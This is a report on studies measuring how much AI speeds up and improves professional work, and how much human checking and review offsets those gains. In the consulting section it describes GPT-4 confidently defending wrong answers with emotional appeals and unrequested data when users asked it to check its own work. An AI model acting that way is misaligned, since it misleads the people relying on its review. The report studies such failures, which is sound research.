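| Measure | Pull requests twice as fast | Pull requests five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
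| Speed gain on old tasks | +33% | +67% |
| Value gain | +41% | +124% |
| Speed gain on new tasks | +50% | +200% |

The gap is widest for what METR calls Cadillac tasks, which people do only because AI has made them quick. *Formal Uplift* reports that one of its two authors began building personal apps once an agent could produce a working one at the first attempt. Work that would have taken months took minutes, but he had written little such software before, which suggests it was never worth much to him.

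The ordering depends on people knowing how long each task takes with AI, and METR accepts that it could reverse if they don't. They could overlook the time spent checking, for example. Suppose each AI-assisted pull request in the first example also adds 20 minutes to a colleague's review, which the engineer has no reason to notice because they see only their own eight hours. Counting both people's time, the speed gain falls from 33% to 9% on the old tasks and from 50% to 13% on the new ones.

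METR thinks the tasks in its two trials probably lie between old and new tasks, because developers chose them knowing they might or might not have AI. So it is unclear whether the speed gain in either trial is larger or smaller than the value gain.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tries to infer the value gain from how much code people produce. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) assumes that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI and that nothing else became faster. In a standard economic model, output then rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. This estimate barely changes if coding is easier or harder to substitute for other research work, because the eightfold rise already reflects how people shift their time in response.

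The weak point of Kwa's estimate is the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. AI may write more lines to do the same thing, and people may produce more code that hardly matters because it takes less effort to write. Kwa's estimate falls to about 2 if AI helps less with important code and AI-written code is 1.83 times as long, a very uncertain figure from METR's first trial. Kwa settles on 2.5, and others at METR disagree with the analysis.

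Evidence from a much larger group suggests that the amount of code produced is a poor measure of how much software gets finished. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared matched developers, drawn from more than 100,000 on GitHub, as they adopted AI tools. Successive tools, up to autonomous agents, raised commits by a cumulative 180%, but the gains were much smaller at later stages of production.

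### What technical workers say they gain

Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI increased the speed and the value of their work. They included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and PhD students, and 48 founders and managers. The median respondent said AI made them 3 times as fast. METR asked three questions about value, including how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI and how many copies of themselves without AI an employer would need to replace them. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR had expected people to report a larger gain in speed than in value, but was surprised that the gap was not wider.

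METR asked about value in several ways so it could check whether people's answers agreed. The answers correlated moderately, and METR removed only 10 of the original 359 respondents for inconsistent or impossible replies. But two of the value questions that should have produced roughly equivalent answers did not. The check is also limited because a person's answers can agree with each other and still be wrong.

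METR had several reasons to suspect that the answers were too high. Of the seven people who reported a tenfold gain or more on at least two of the value questions, two had public work that METR could inspect, and it was confident that both had overstated their gain. METR's own staff reported smaller value gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the overestimates in the first trial. But they may also have overcorrected, or the difference may reflect the work they do. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so those with strong views on AI may be overrepresented.

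The respondents' memories of the previous year are another reason for caution. They put their value gain in March 2025 at a median of 1.3 times. At about that time, developers in METR's first trial forecast that AI would cut their task time by 24%, making them 1.32 times as fast, but it slowed them down. The survey respondents did different work and may have gained, but a similar belief was badly wrong in the one group where METR could test it.

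The survey also asked how people review what AI produces. METR has not yet analysed those answers, so it is not known whether people who check more carefully report smaller gains.

### Designs that could replace the trial

METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that developers are more willing to work without AI. Another option is to assign each developer to use AI for all of their tasks or for none. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but those who depend on AI would be even less likely to join, and differences between developers would make the estimate less precise.

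Researchers could also give everyone the same task, as in the earlier web-server trial. This would stop developers from choosing which tasks enter the comparison, but it would lose the real project work that was the main strength of METR's trials. For developers who run several agents at once, METR's transcript study suggests letting them work on several tasks at the same time or giving them larger tasks that they can divide among agents.

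METR's other proposals don't use a comparison group. It plans to track how its developers use AI by examining public code and session records, to combine better survey questions with studies of how people spend their time, and to keep testing what agents can do alone. These methods don't require anyone to give up AI, but researchers would have to estimate how long the work would have taken without it.

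The essay *we need to get serious about uplift studies* suggests comparing people who use the current model with people who use the next one. Nobody has to work without AI, and researchers can keep writing new tasks. But the tasks must be easy to grade, and AI companies have strong reasons to train their next models on that kind of work. The measured improvement may therefore be larger than what people get in their jobs.

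METR has since piloted a version of this design with a fixed task, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026). METR randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning (further training of an AI model) run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. Nobody worked without AI, so the net time saved by using AI cannot be calculated from this result. Checking was also easy, as in the web-server trial, because a computer can time a script automatically.

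## Consultants who worked faster with GPT-4 and were more often wrong

METR's trials recorded how long programmers took but not how many errors remained in their finished code, so they can't show whether working faster led to more mistakes. An experiment at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, measured both speed and errors. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, randomly assigned 758 of the firm's consultants to work with or without OpenAI's GPT-4, the most capable model then available. The consultants took part in May and June 2023, almost three years before the journal article came out in March 2026 (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 2026).

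Every consultant first did a practice task without AI. For the main task, one group continued without AI, another could use GPT-4, and a third could use GPT-4 after about half an hour of training in how to prompt it.

### Product ideas, where GPT-4 did well

About half the consultants had to develop a new shoe for a neglected market. Their 18 tasks included listing ideas, dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could produce good answers from simple prompts.

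Consultants with GPT-4 reached the last question in 25% less time on average. Those with GPT-4 alone took 61 minutes and those who also had the training took 65, compared with 84 for those without AI. Business students graded the answers without knowing which involved AI. Their average grade was 4.4 out of 10 for work done without AI, 5.7 for work done with GPT-4 alone, and 5.9 for work done with GPT-4 and the training.

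The session lasted exactly 90 minutes, and the unaided group answered only 82% of the questions, so some of its members probably ran out of time. If so, the real time saving was larger than 25%.

But consultants had little reason to check anything. The graders scored creativity, analysis, writing and persuasiveness, and nobody verified what the answers said about the footwear market. In its own account of the experiment, BCG reports that submissions tended to rank about 17 percentile points lower for every 10% they differed from GPT-4's draft. The changes may not have caused the lower ranks, since weaker consultants may have made more of them. Still, the correlation suggests that on this task a consultant could get a better grade by pasting in the draft without checking it.

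### A business case chosen to mislead GPT-4

The other consultants wrote a note of 500 to 750 words to the head of a fictional clothing company, recommending which of its three brands to invest in to increase revenue. They had a spreadsheet of financial results and interviews with company insiders. The interviews included details that changed the answer, although the spreadsheet appeared to contain everything the consultants needed. The researchers designed the case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong on the first attempt, but consultants could still solve it by reading the material themselves or by guiding GPT-4 through it. They could hand in the note as soon as they finished.

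| Group | Correct | Average time | Change in time | Extra wrong answers per 100 | Break-even defect cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 84.5% | 37.7 min | | | |
| GPT-4 alone | 70.6% | 30.9 min | −18% | 13.9 | 49 min |
| GPT-4 and training | 60.0% | 26.2 min | −30% | 24.5 | 47 min |

Lijo calculated the last column from the published figures by dividing the minutes saved per note by the extra wrong answers per note. This is 11.5 divided by 0.245 for the group with training, and 6.8 divided by 0.139 for the group with GPT-4 alone.

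For a client, the tool was therefore worth using only if someone could find and undo a wrong recommendation in less than about 48 minutes. Over a hundred such notes, the trained consultants would save about 19 hours and deliver 24 or 25 more wrong recommendations than without AI. If each of those takes one eight-hour day to correct, correcting them would take 196 hours, roughly ten times the time saved. A company that had already put money into the wrong brand would lose far more than a day. Lijo doubts that many clients would accept that trade-off.

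A consultancy would not know which notes were wrong, so it could try to catch the errors by having a colleague review every note. But if each review took longer than 11.5 minutes, reviewing would take more time than the trained group had saved, even if the reviewer caught every mistake.

The wrong notes would also have been hard to spot. Other graders, who did not know the correct answer, rated how coherent and persuasive each note was. The average was 5.9 out of 10 without AI, 6.9 with GPT-4 alone and 7.3 with GPT-4 and training. Among notes with wrong answers, the assisted ones also scored higher.

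The break-even figures are imprecise. Consultants with GPT-4 alone seem to have already been faster than the others on the practice task. Adjusting for that and for their backgrounds reduces their time saving to 4.7 minutes and their break-even figure to about 32 minutes, while the trained group's break-even figure barely changes, at 46 minutes. Chance matters more than these adjustments. The 95% confidence interval for the extra errors with GPT-4 alone runs from about 3.5 to 24 per hundred notes, and that uncertainty alone means the break-even figure could be anywhere from half an hour to more than three hours. The study also used a single case, which the researchers had picked because GPT-4 handled it badly, so it can't show how often consultants meet such cases at work.

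### Why they accepted wrong answers

Nobody timed checking separately, and only the consultant who wrote a note could check it before handing it in. The shorter times and extra errors suggest that the consultants checked too little. BCG reports that many of them took GPT-4's wrong answer at face value.

One explanation is that the consultants trusted GPT-4 too much. Many told BCG that they found its reasons very convincing. Skill gave only limited protection, since even the consultants who had done best on the practice task did 17% worse with GPT-4 than without it. One group received training that included an example of GPT-4 failing at this kind of reasoning and a caution against relying on it, yet that group made the most errors. BCG wonders whether the training made people overconfident. The difference between the two GPT-4 groups could be chance (p = 0.08), but there is no sign that the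 warning helped. Perhaps it was too general to make consultants doubt a particular answer, even if they accepted that GPT-4 sometimes reasons badly.

Low stakes would produce the same pattern. The company was fictional, so a wrong answer harmed no client, and a consultant who finished early could move on. Taking part did count towards annual bonuses at BCG, and managers heard who was in the top 20%. But only the bottom 5% lost their recognition for taking part, and more than 15% of every group got the case wrong, so most people with a wrong answer probably lost nothing. A consultant who knew how unreliable GPT-4 was might still have decided that a careful check was not worth the effort.

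As Lijo points out, the published data fit both explanations, and an experiment that varied the stakes or revealed the model's error rate could distinguish them. Researchers could give everyone the same case and model, tell a random half how often the model gets such cases wrong, and independently offer a random half a much larger reward for a correct answer. If people trusted the model too much, learning the error rate should make them check longer and make fewer mistakes, even for the ordinary reward. If they already knew the risk but didn't care enough, their checking should change much more with the larger reward than with the information. Varying only the reward would not distinguish the explanations, because people who underestimate a risk also take more care when more is at stake. Lijo has tested the effect of error-rate information on an AI reviewer, which checked less when its instructions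 understated the error rate, but that is not evidence about people.

Some consultants may have checked GPT-4's answers and still been misled. Fortune (2026) describes follow-up research in which some asked GPT-4 to check its own work and then believed its confident defence of a wrong answer. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, GPT-4 responded to such challenges with appeals to logic, trust and emotion, and with large amounts of data and analysis that nobody had requested. Hila Lifshitz, a co-author of the research, told MIT Sloan that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised", which is a broad conclusion to draw from one model released in 2023. Consultants who kept control of the analysis and relied on their own judgement mostly avoided this, so the problem seems to be asking the same model to do the checking. If so, a larger reward might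 lead people to check for longer without making fewer errors, unless they go back to the interviews and the spreadsheet.

### Writing tasks with no facts to check

In other trials, speed and quality improved together, as they did on the shoe task. Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gave 453 professionals short writing tasks from their own occupations, such as press releases, brief reports and delicate emails. A random half could use ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. This group took 40% less time, about 16 minutes instead of 27, and the quality of their work was 18% higher. Three experienced people from the same occupations graded each text without knowing who had used AI.

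The writers did little checking. A third said they submitted ChatGPT's first draft unedited. Those who did edit were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting in the text, and most of their changes were superficial. Longer editing did not lead to higher grades, and the finished texts scored no better than raw ChatGPT output.

The grades could not reflect careful checking because the tasks did not require precise facts. Noy and Zhang left out such requirements partly because verifying every claim in open-ended research would have cost too much. They expect fact-checking to reduce the time saved in real jobs. In the trial, eleven minutes of looking things up would have cancelled the whole saving, although the writing would still have been better.

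Noy and Zhang also varied the rewards. Some participants earned an extra $3 for a grade of 6 or 7 out of 7, on top of a dollar per point, and ChatGPT saved them about as much time as it saved the others. This doesn't count against low stakes as an explanation for the consultants' errors, because a bigger prize for a high grade gives people no reason to edit more when more editing doesn't raise the grade.

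### Support agents who read every suggestion

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software company as it introduced an AI assistant, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. The assistant, built on an early GPT model, suggested replies during text chats with small businesses that had technical problems. Checking these suggestions was part of the agents' job. They decided whether to send, change or ignore each one, and on average they followed 38% of them.

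Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour, so each resolved issue took about 13% less working time. Individual chats became 8.5% shorter, and agents handled more chats at once. The measured working hours include any time agents spent reading and rejecting suggestions, so the gain is net of their own checking. Customers provided another check, because a bad answer usually leaves the problem unsolved. The share of chats that ended in a resolution rose slightly, possibly by chance, and customer satisfaction did not change.

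The gain varied with skill. The least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36% more issues per hour. The most skilled fifth resolved no more than before, and their resolution rate and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the tool may distract the best agents or lead them to choose an easier option than writing their own reply. Even so, the best agents followed more of its suggestions over time. This resembles the consultants' behaviour on a much smaller scale. The agents' choices had real consequences because their bonuses usually depended on speed and on resolving problems.

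The assistant also produced no output when it had too little training data for a situation. GPT-4 answered the consulting case whether or not it could solve it, so the consultant had to notice when the answer was wrong.

Managers decided who received access and when, so this was not a full randomized trial. The company's limited capacity for training sessions also affected the timing. The researchers compared each agent's results before and after access with those of colleagues who did not yet have it. The company had also run a pilot with about 50 agents, assigning access at random. The researchers no longer had data on the pilot's control group, so they compared the 22 agents who got the tool with other colleagues and found similar gains.

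### Newer trials

All of these results come from models released between 2020 and 2023. Today's models are far more capable, and one of them might well solve the clothing case at the first attempt. Dell'Acqua and colleagues say that a new model can bring a task within reach at any time. The 60% and 70.6% therefore describe consultants using the GPT-4 of April 2023 and don't show how often AI-assisted consultants are wrong now.

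More recent trials have had mixed results. METR's developers in early 2025 were slower with AI. Lijo also summarizes a 2025 paper by Goh and colleagues in which physicians with AI took about two minutes longer per case but scored 6.5% higher on clinical reasoning, the opposite of the consultants' trade-off. Goh and colleagues reported quality as a score rather than an error rate, so we can't calculate a break-even defect cost for the physicians.

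*Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (Stewart, Anise and colleagues, September 2026) reported a randomized trial with 50 product designers and 50 product managers. All four authors work for Figma, a design-software company, and the trial tested Figma Make, its tool for creating and editing designs from written prompts. An outside research firm recruited the participants and ran the sessions.

Participants had to change a social media app to match a picture of the finished result. They converted it to dark colours, added an item to a menu and built a comment panel that opened with a click. A moderator compared each design with the picture and stopped the clock only once the two matched. The recorded time therefore includes checking and rework, but checking against a picture is much easier than checking when a designer has to decide what the result should look like.

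People with the tool took about 20% less time on average across the tasks. Product managers accounted for most of the saving, with their total time falling by 35%. The evidence is weaker for designers. Their saving was 17% in one analysis, barely distinguishable from chance, and 8% in another, which could easily be chance. Designers were clearly faster only on the comment panel task. As in customer support, the people with the least skill at the work gained the most.

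The trial timed only the tasks that people finished, so it probably understates the managers' gain. Access to the tool raised the share of managers who completed the comment panel by 38 percentage points. The average time with AI therefore includes managers who probably would not have finished without it and may well have been slower than the rest.

Stewart and colleagues measured quality by asking participants to rate their own designs. Managers with the tool were more likely than those without it to call their designs much better than their usual work, while designers' ratings did not differ reliably. The moderators' comparison ruled out designs that looked wrong, but a design can match a picture and still have a messy structure that a colleague would discover only when trying to change it.

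## Benchmarks that look much less favourable once experts review the work

Trials with real workers take months, and newer models have often replaced the ones tested by the time the results appear. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that an AI model does alone, so it can give a result for a new model much sooner. But the score leaves out the time a person would spend checking and fixing the work before using it. Researchers have added some of that human work to the results of two well-known benchmarks, one for professional tasks and one for code.

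### From 100 times faster to 1.12 times

OpenAI built GDPval to test models on the kind of work professionals are paid for, such as legal briefs, engineering blueprints and nursing care plans. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by people with an average of 14 years' experience. The speed figures come from 220 of these tasks. Other professionals in the same occupation ranked the AI's work against a human expert's, without labels on either.

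OpenAI claimed that models were roughly 100 times faster than experts in *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), which announced the benchmark. It acknowledged that the figure leaves out the human oversight, repeated attempts and integration that a workplace would need.

In the appendix to their paper, Patwardhan and colleagues estimate what happens when an expert has to review the output. In the simplest procedure, the expert asks for one draft, reviews it and does the whole task by hand if the draft isn't good enough:

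expected time with one try = M + R + (1 − w) × H

M is the model's time, R is the time an expert takes to review a draft, and H is the time an expert takes to do the task unaided. The chance that the draft is acceptable is w, for which the paper uses the share of drafts that graders preferred to the human expert's work. For GPT-5, the highest-scoring OpenAI model in the test, w was 39%. An average task took an expert 404 minutes, a review took 109 and GPT-5 needed about 4.5:

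4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes

The expert is then 1.12 times as fast, an 11% reduction in time.

The expert could also ask for up to n drafts, reviewing each one, before giving up and doing the task by hand:

expected time with up to n tries = (M + R) × [1 − (1 − w)^n] ÷ w + (1 − w)^n × H

The first part is the time spent producing and reviewing drafts, and the second is the time spent on tasks where every draft fails. With GPT-5, the total is 333 minutes for up to two tries and 317 for up to three. If the expert never gives up, the second part disappears:

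(4.5 + 109) ÷ 0.39 = 291 minutes

That makes the expert 1.39 times as fast (28% less time), after reviewing an average of 2.6 drafts per task.

| Model | Drafts preferred to the expert's | Speedup counting only the model's time | One try (change in time) | Unlimited tries (change in time) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× (+15%) | 0.46× (+117%) |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× (−2%) | 1.06× (−6%) |
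| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× (−7%) | 1.28× (−22%) |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× (−11%) | 1.39× (−28%) |

Counting review time reverses the ranking of the models. GPT-4o produces drafts the fastest, but it would slow the expert down because too few of its drafts are acceptable. Requesting and reviewing a GPT-5 draft takes 113.5 minutes on average, and an acceptable draft replaces 404 minutes of the expert's work. At these averages, AI saves time only if more than about 28% of drafts are acceptable (113.5 ÷ 404), and below that rate each further attempt increases the expected loss of time.

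### What a failed draft costs

Even if every draft were acceptable, the expert would still spend 113.5 minutes per task, so this way of working can't be more than 3.56 times as fast as working unaided. Lijo points out that this limit, an instance of the general ceiling on speedup, can be calculated without knowing how good the drafts are. Generating the drafts instantly would raise the limit only to about 3.7.

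Whether the speedup is closer to 1.12 or 3.56 depends mostly on what happens after a draft fails. Patwardhan and colleagues assume the expert discards it and starts again, and this rework takes up 246 of the 360 minutes. But an expert might only have to correct a formula or add a missing section. If repairing a failed draft took half as long as doing the task from scratch, one try would make the expert 1.7 times as fast, or 2.3 times if it took a quarter as long. Lijo therefore treats the published inputs as compatible with any speedup from 1.12 to 3.56.

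Some evidence suggests that it is too pessimistic to assume experts would redo every losing draft. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate the GPT-5 drafts that had lost to the human's work. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and in 23% the new rater preferred GPT-5's version. Most of the rest, nearly half of the total, were "acceptable but subpar". If experts redid only the bad and catastrophic drafts, they would redo about 18% of all tasks and be 2.2 times as fast. But they would also hand over work weaker than their own on nearly three tasks in ten, so part of the time saved would come from accepting lower quality.

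### Assumptions about the review

The 109 minutes is the average time graders took the first time they graded a task. Nobody timed experts checking a GPT-5 draft they intended to use. Graders had to get to know the task, compare at least two pieces of work and justify their ranking, so someone checking a single draft of their own task might be quicker. A real review could also take longer, because a grader can tell which of two reports is better without tracing every figure to its source. If a real review took half as long, GPT-5's speedup with one try would be 1.32 and the limit would be 6.8.

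The formulas also assume that reviewers catch every unacceptable draft. That is unlikely, given that two graders agreed on which piece of work was better only 71% of the time. About 3% of the ratings of GPT-5's losing drafts were "catastrophic", meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, or roughly two in every hundred drafts overall. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate leaves out the cost of such mistakes. Nobody counted the defects that would remain after review, so we cannot calculate the break-even cost per defect, at which those defects would cancel out the value of the time saved.

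Other omissions make AI look worse than it should. People's work is often reviewed too, but the calculation adds review time only to the AI's drafts. If every finished piece of human work also needed a 109-minute review, a task would take 513 minutes without AI and 426 with one GPT-5 draft, a speedup of 1.20. The 404-minute figure for human work may also be too low. It rests on experts' own reports, and a summary table in the same paper gives an average of 9.5 hours for the 220 tasks. With that average, and without the added review of human work, the speedup would be 1.24.

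The formulas don't count the time spent preparing instructions, because each GDPval task came with a complete description and the necessary files. When the researchers cut the descriptions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find particular data, GPT-5 did worse. Trying the model once saves 44 minutes on average, so an expert who spent 44 minutes writing down what they already knew about the task would save no time.

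The published speedups are based on overall averages, as if drafts failed equally often on short and long tasks. But models won less often on longer tasks, so the tasks with failed drafts probably made up more than 61% of the experts' hours. If they made up 72%, the saving from one try would disappear.

For a similar reason, the estimate for repeated tries depends on how much success rates vary between tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues think their formula understates the gains from AI, because an expert would improve the prompt after each failure and get quicker at reviewing. But some tasks may be beyond the model however often the expert asks. Suppose GPT-5 had a 68% chance of success on half of the tasks and a 10% chance on the others. The average would still be 39%, but an expert who never gave up would review an average of 5.7 drafts per task and take 651 minutes, far longer than working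 alone. To get anything like the 1.39, the expert would have to recognize early which tasks to give up on.

### What better models change

In the original GDPval test, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's updated results put the top model at roughly 74%. Patwardhan and colleagues kept the original speed table in the later conference version of their paper, but the new score can go into the same formulas if we assume that a tie counts as acceptable, a review still takes 109 minutes, and the model takes as long as GPT-5 did.

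| Share of drafts at least as good as the expert's | One try (change in time) | Unlimited tries (change in time) |
|---|---|---|
| 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 1.24× (−20%) | 1.69× (−41%) |
| 74% (top model in the update) | 1.85× (−46%) | 2.63× (−62%) |

The model takes so little time that a wrong guess about it would barely change these figures. Review time matters much more. With a 74% score and one try, review takes half of the expert's remaining time, compared with 30% for GPT-5. Better drafts may be quicker to review, or slower if their remaining errors are harder to find, but GDPval doesn't measure either effect.

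The calculation can't be extended to OpenAI's newest models. The company gave no GDPval score when it announced GPT-6 Astra, as EconoTimes (2026) reported.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, tested six recent models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff judged the results by the standards they apply to human work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that even these newer models fell short of the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

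A 65% score doesn't mean that 65% of the work was ready to use. Even if every draft needs some repair, though, AI can still save time if the repairs are quick enough. With GDPval's average times, repairing a draft would have to take less than 72% of the time needed to do the task from scratch. Only measuring repair time would show whether it does.

### Code that passes its tests but not its reviewers

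For code, automatic tests replace the human grader. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, contains 500 real problems from open-source projects. A model passes if its code satisfies tests written by the people who originally fixed the problem. These tests run quickly and cost little, but project maintainers also care about things that tests don't cover.

In a study published in March 2026, METR asked four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the benchmark's projects, to review the code as they would any other pull request. They judged 296 AI-written pull requests covering 95 of the problems, and 265 of those pull requests had passed the automatic tests. The code came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

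Maintainers can disagree about what counts as good code, so METR measured how often they would reject code written by people. It mixed in 47 human-written solutions that the projects had merged years earlier, without telling the maintainers who had written each solution. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written solutions, so METR divided the acceptance rate for AI-written code by 68%. For example, if maintainers accepted 34% of a model's pull requests, its adjusted rate would be 50%.

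After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI-written pull requests that passed the tests. Across all the problems, including those where the code failed the tests, the automatic score was about 24 percentage points higher than the adjusted share that maintainers would merge.

The adjustment assumes that maintainers turn down good AI-written code as often as they turned down the human solutions. It can't correct for bad code that they let through. The sample of human solutions is also small, so the true acceptance rate for such work could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, which would change the 50% in the example to anything from 43% to 63%. METR's published intervals leave out this uncertainty. But METR also tried counting a pull request as a success if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being ready. About 85% of the human solutions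 met this looser criterion, and the result for AI was much the same as before.

Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting code that had passed the tests: it was poorly written or ignored the project's conventions, it broke other parts of the project, or it did not properly fix the original problem, which the tests were supposed to check. A maintainer who accepted passing code without reading it would therefore merge real faults as well as untidy code.

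The mix of reasons for failure differed between models. Claude 4 Opus had nearly the same acceptance rate as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its failures were only about code quality. The improvement from Claude 4 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality, and GPT-5 was clearly weaker than Anthropic's models in that area. Maintainers' acceptance rates seemed to rise 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the automatic scores. METR considers that evidence weak because the difference shrinks and could easily be chance when only models that led the field at their release are included.

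Some features of the review favoured the AI. For example, METR told maintainers to ignore a lack of tests, although they would normally insist on having them. Other features worked against the AI, because the maintainers lacked the automatic checks they usually rely on and may have recognized some of the old human solutions.

The most important caveat is that the agents had a single attempt and never saw the maintainers' objections, so they could not revise their code as a human contributor would. METR therefore does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code, and it expects better instructions would solve many of the quality problems. But each round of comments adds to the time maintainers spend checking, and the study shows only how much code needed another round, not how many rounds it would take.

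Automatic tests can also reject good code. This was rare in METR's sample, where maintainers reviewed failed code for 27 problems and found a wrongly rejected solution for only one of them. It is more common elsewhere. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor, which concluded that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned and so failed correct solutions, while others checked so little that they passed incomplete ones. A test score can therefore be too low or too high, and a developer who relies on faulty tests may waste time repairing code that already works.

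### The minutes needed to finish the job

METR had earlier estimated how long such repairs take in a smaller comparison. Its *Research Update* (2025) covers 18 tasks from two of the projects in its first developer trial. These tasks had taken human developers 1.3 hours on average. METR gave each task to a coding agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ran the tests that the human developer had written, and then examined 15 of the results in full.

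The agent's code passed the tests in 38% of attempts (±19 percentage points). None of the 15 pull requests that METR examined was ready to merge, including the four that had passed.

| Problem | Failed the tests (11) | Passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar errors | 73% | 75% |
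| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Each of these faults might be easy to fix, but every pull request had at least three of them. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a pull request ready to merge. For the four that had passed the tests, the estimate was 26 minutes, about a third of the time an average task had taken by hand, and none would take less than 15 minutes.

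METR calls these estimates very rough. Its staff made them by comparing the agent's code with the human version, and nobody carried out the repairs. The two projects have unusually strict standards, so the same code might need less work elsewhere. The agent was also basic.

Taken at face value, though, 42 minutes of repairs on a 78-minute task means that AI would save time only if writing the instructions, waiting, and reading the code closely enough to find its faults took less than 36 minutes in total. The developers in METR's first trial used similar models on the same kind of work and took longer than they would have without AI, although they mostly worked alongside the AI instead of repairing a finished pull request.

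## Code review at a large software company as AI writes more of the code

METR's first trial timed the developers who used AI, but not the colleagues who read their pull requests. At a company where nearly everyone uses AI, the extra time those colleagues spend on review may offset much of the time that authors save. When an author submits an agent's code without reading it, the reviewer has to check it while knowing less than the author about what the change was for.

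*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) examines code review from the reviewers' side at a large multinational software company. The paper doesn't name the company, but three of its four authors work at Microsoft. Kaia Newman, who led the study as an intern there, is not the author of *Not So Fast*. The team interviewed 24 developers, most of whom had very heavy review loads, and then surveyed 2,590 others in July and August 2026. The median respondent reviewed code for 6 to 10 hours a week, or 15% to 25% of a 40-hour week.

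### From lines of code to design and intent

Newman and colleagues asked 322 developers with experience from before AI-assisted coding how their reviewing had changed. Most (71%) said it had moved towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. More than half (56%) said they now spend more effort checking that a change solves the right problem, and 15% disagreed.

Interviewees gave two reasons for the move. Some trusted AI tools to catch small errors first, which left them free to think about design. Others had too much code to read line by line. The first reason suggests that review is improving and the second suggests that people are checking less than they would like, but the survey can't distinguish between them.

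Some of the work has also moved from planning into review. In the survey, 44% of respondents said authors now discuss design with them less in advance, and 20% disagreed. Interviewees explained that AI makes it easy to build a design and see how it looks. A reviewer who objects to the whole approach may then do so only after the change is finished.

Among respondents, 62% say code review feels less like a chance to mentor the author than before, and 56% find it more mentally draining.

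### What makes the checking harder

In the survey, 56% of developers said keeping up with the volume of reviews had become more difficult, and 22% said it had become easier.

| Problem | Happens at least half the time | More often since AI | Less often since AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change is too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| Reviewer feels pressure to go faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| Review is less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
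| Reviewer spends extra time on a poorly explained change | 34% | 42% | 25% |
| Description lacks needed context | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| Code is subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| Author can't explain or justify the change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

The shift of checking time from author to reviewer is clearest when authors can't explain their code, though this is not the most common problem. Reviewers used to be able to ask why the author had done something a certain way. Now the author may not know, and some authors pass the reviewer's comments on to the agent. One interviewee described the result as "more responsibility on the people who are reviewing and zero responsibility on the authors".

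Reviewers used to save time by reading a trusted colleague's code less closely than a beginner's. If they don't know how much of a change the colleague wrote or even read, that person's track record is little help in judging it. One interviewee now reviews every pull request as closely as if an intern had written it.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a separate survey of 239 practitioners, had similar findings. Reviewers did not reject AI-written changes on principle, but their willingness to spend time on one depended on whether it had a limited scope, a stated reason, evidence of testing, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code later.

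AI has reduced some problems in code review. Missing context in descriptions is now less common, probably because AI writes descriptions readily. Survey respondents also reported fewer repeated mistakes and fewer authors who ignored their comments, but interviewees reported more of both. Newman and colleagues suggest that the groups differed because they picked most interviewees for their heavy review loads. If so, the burden may fall mainly on a fairly small group of experienced people, and an average across all developers would understate the burden on them.

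Only 9% of the people invited took part in the survey, and those who were struggling with reviews may have been more likely to reply. No one timed reviews before and after AI arrived. The survey is good evidence of what reviewers find difficult, but it doesn't measure how many of the hours code authors saved were lost to reviewing.

### Sending the work back to the author

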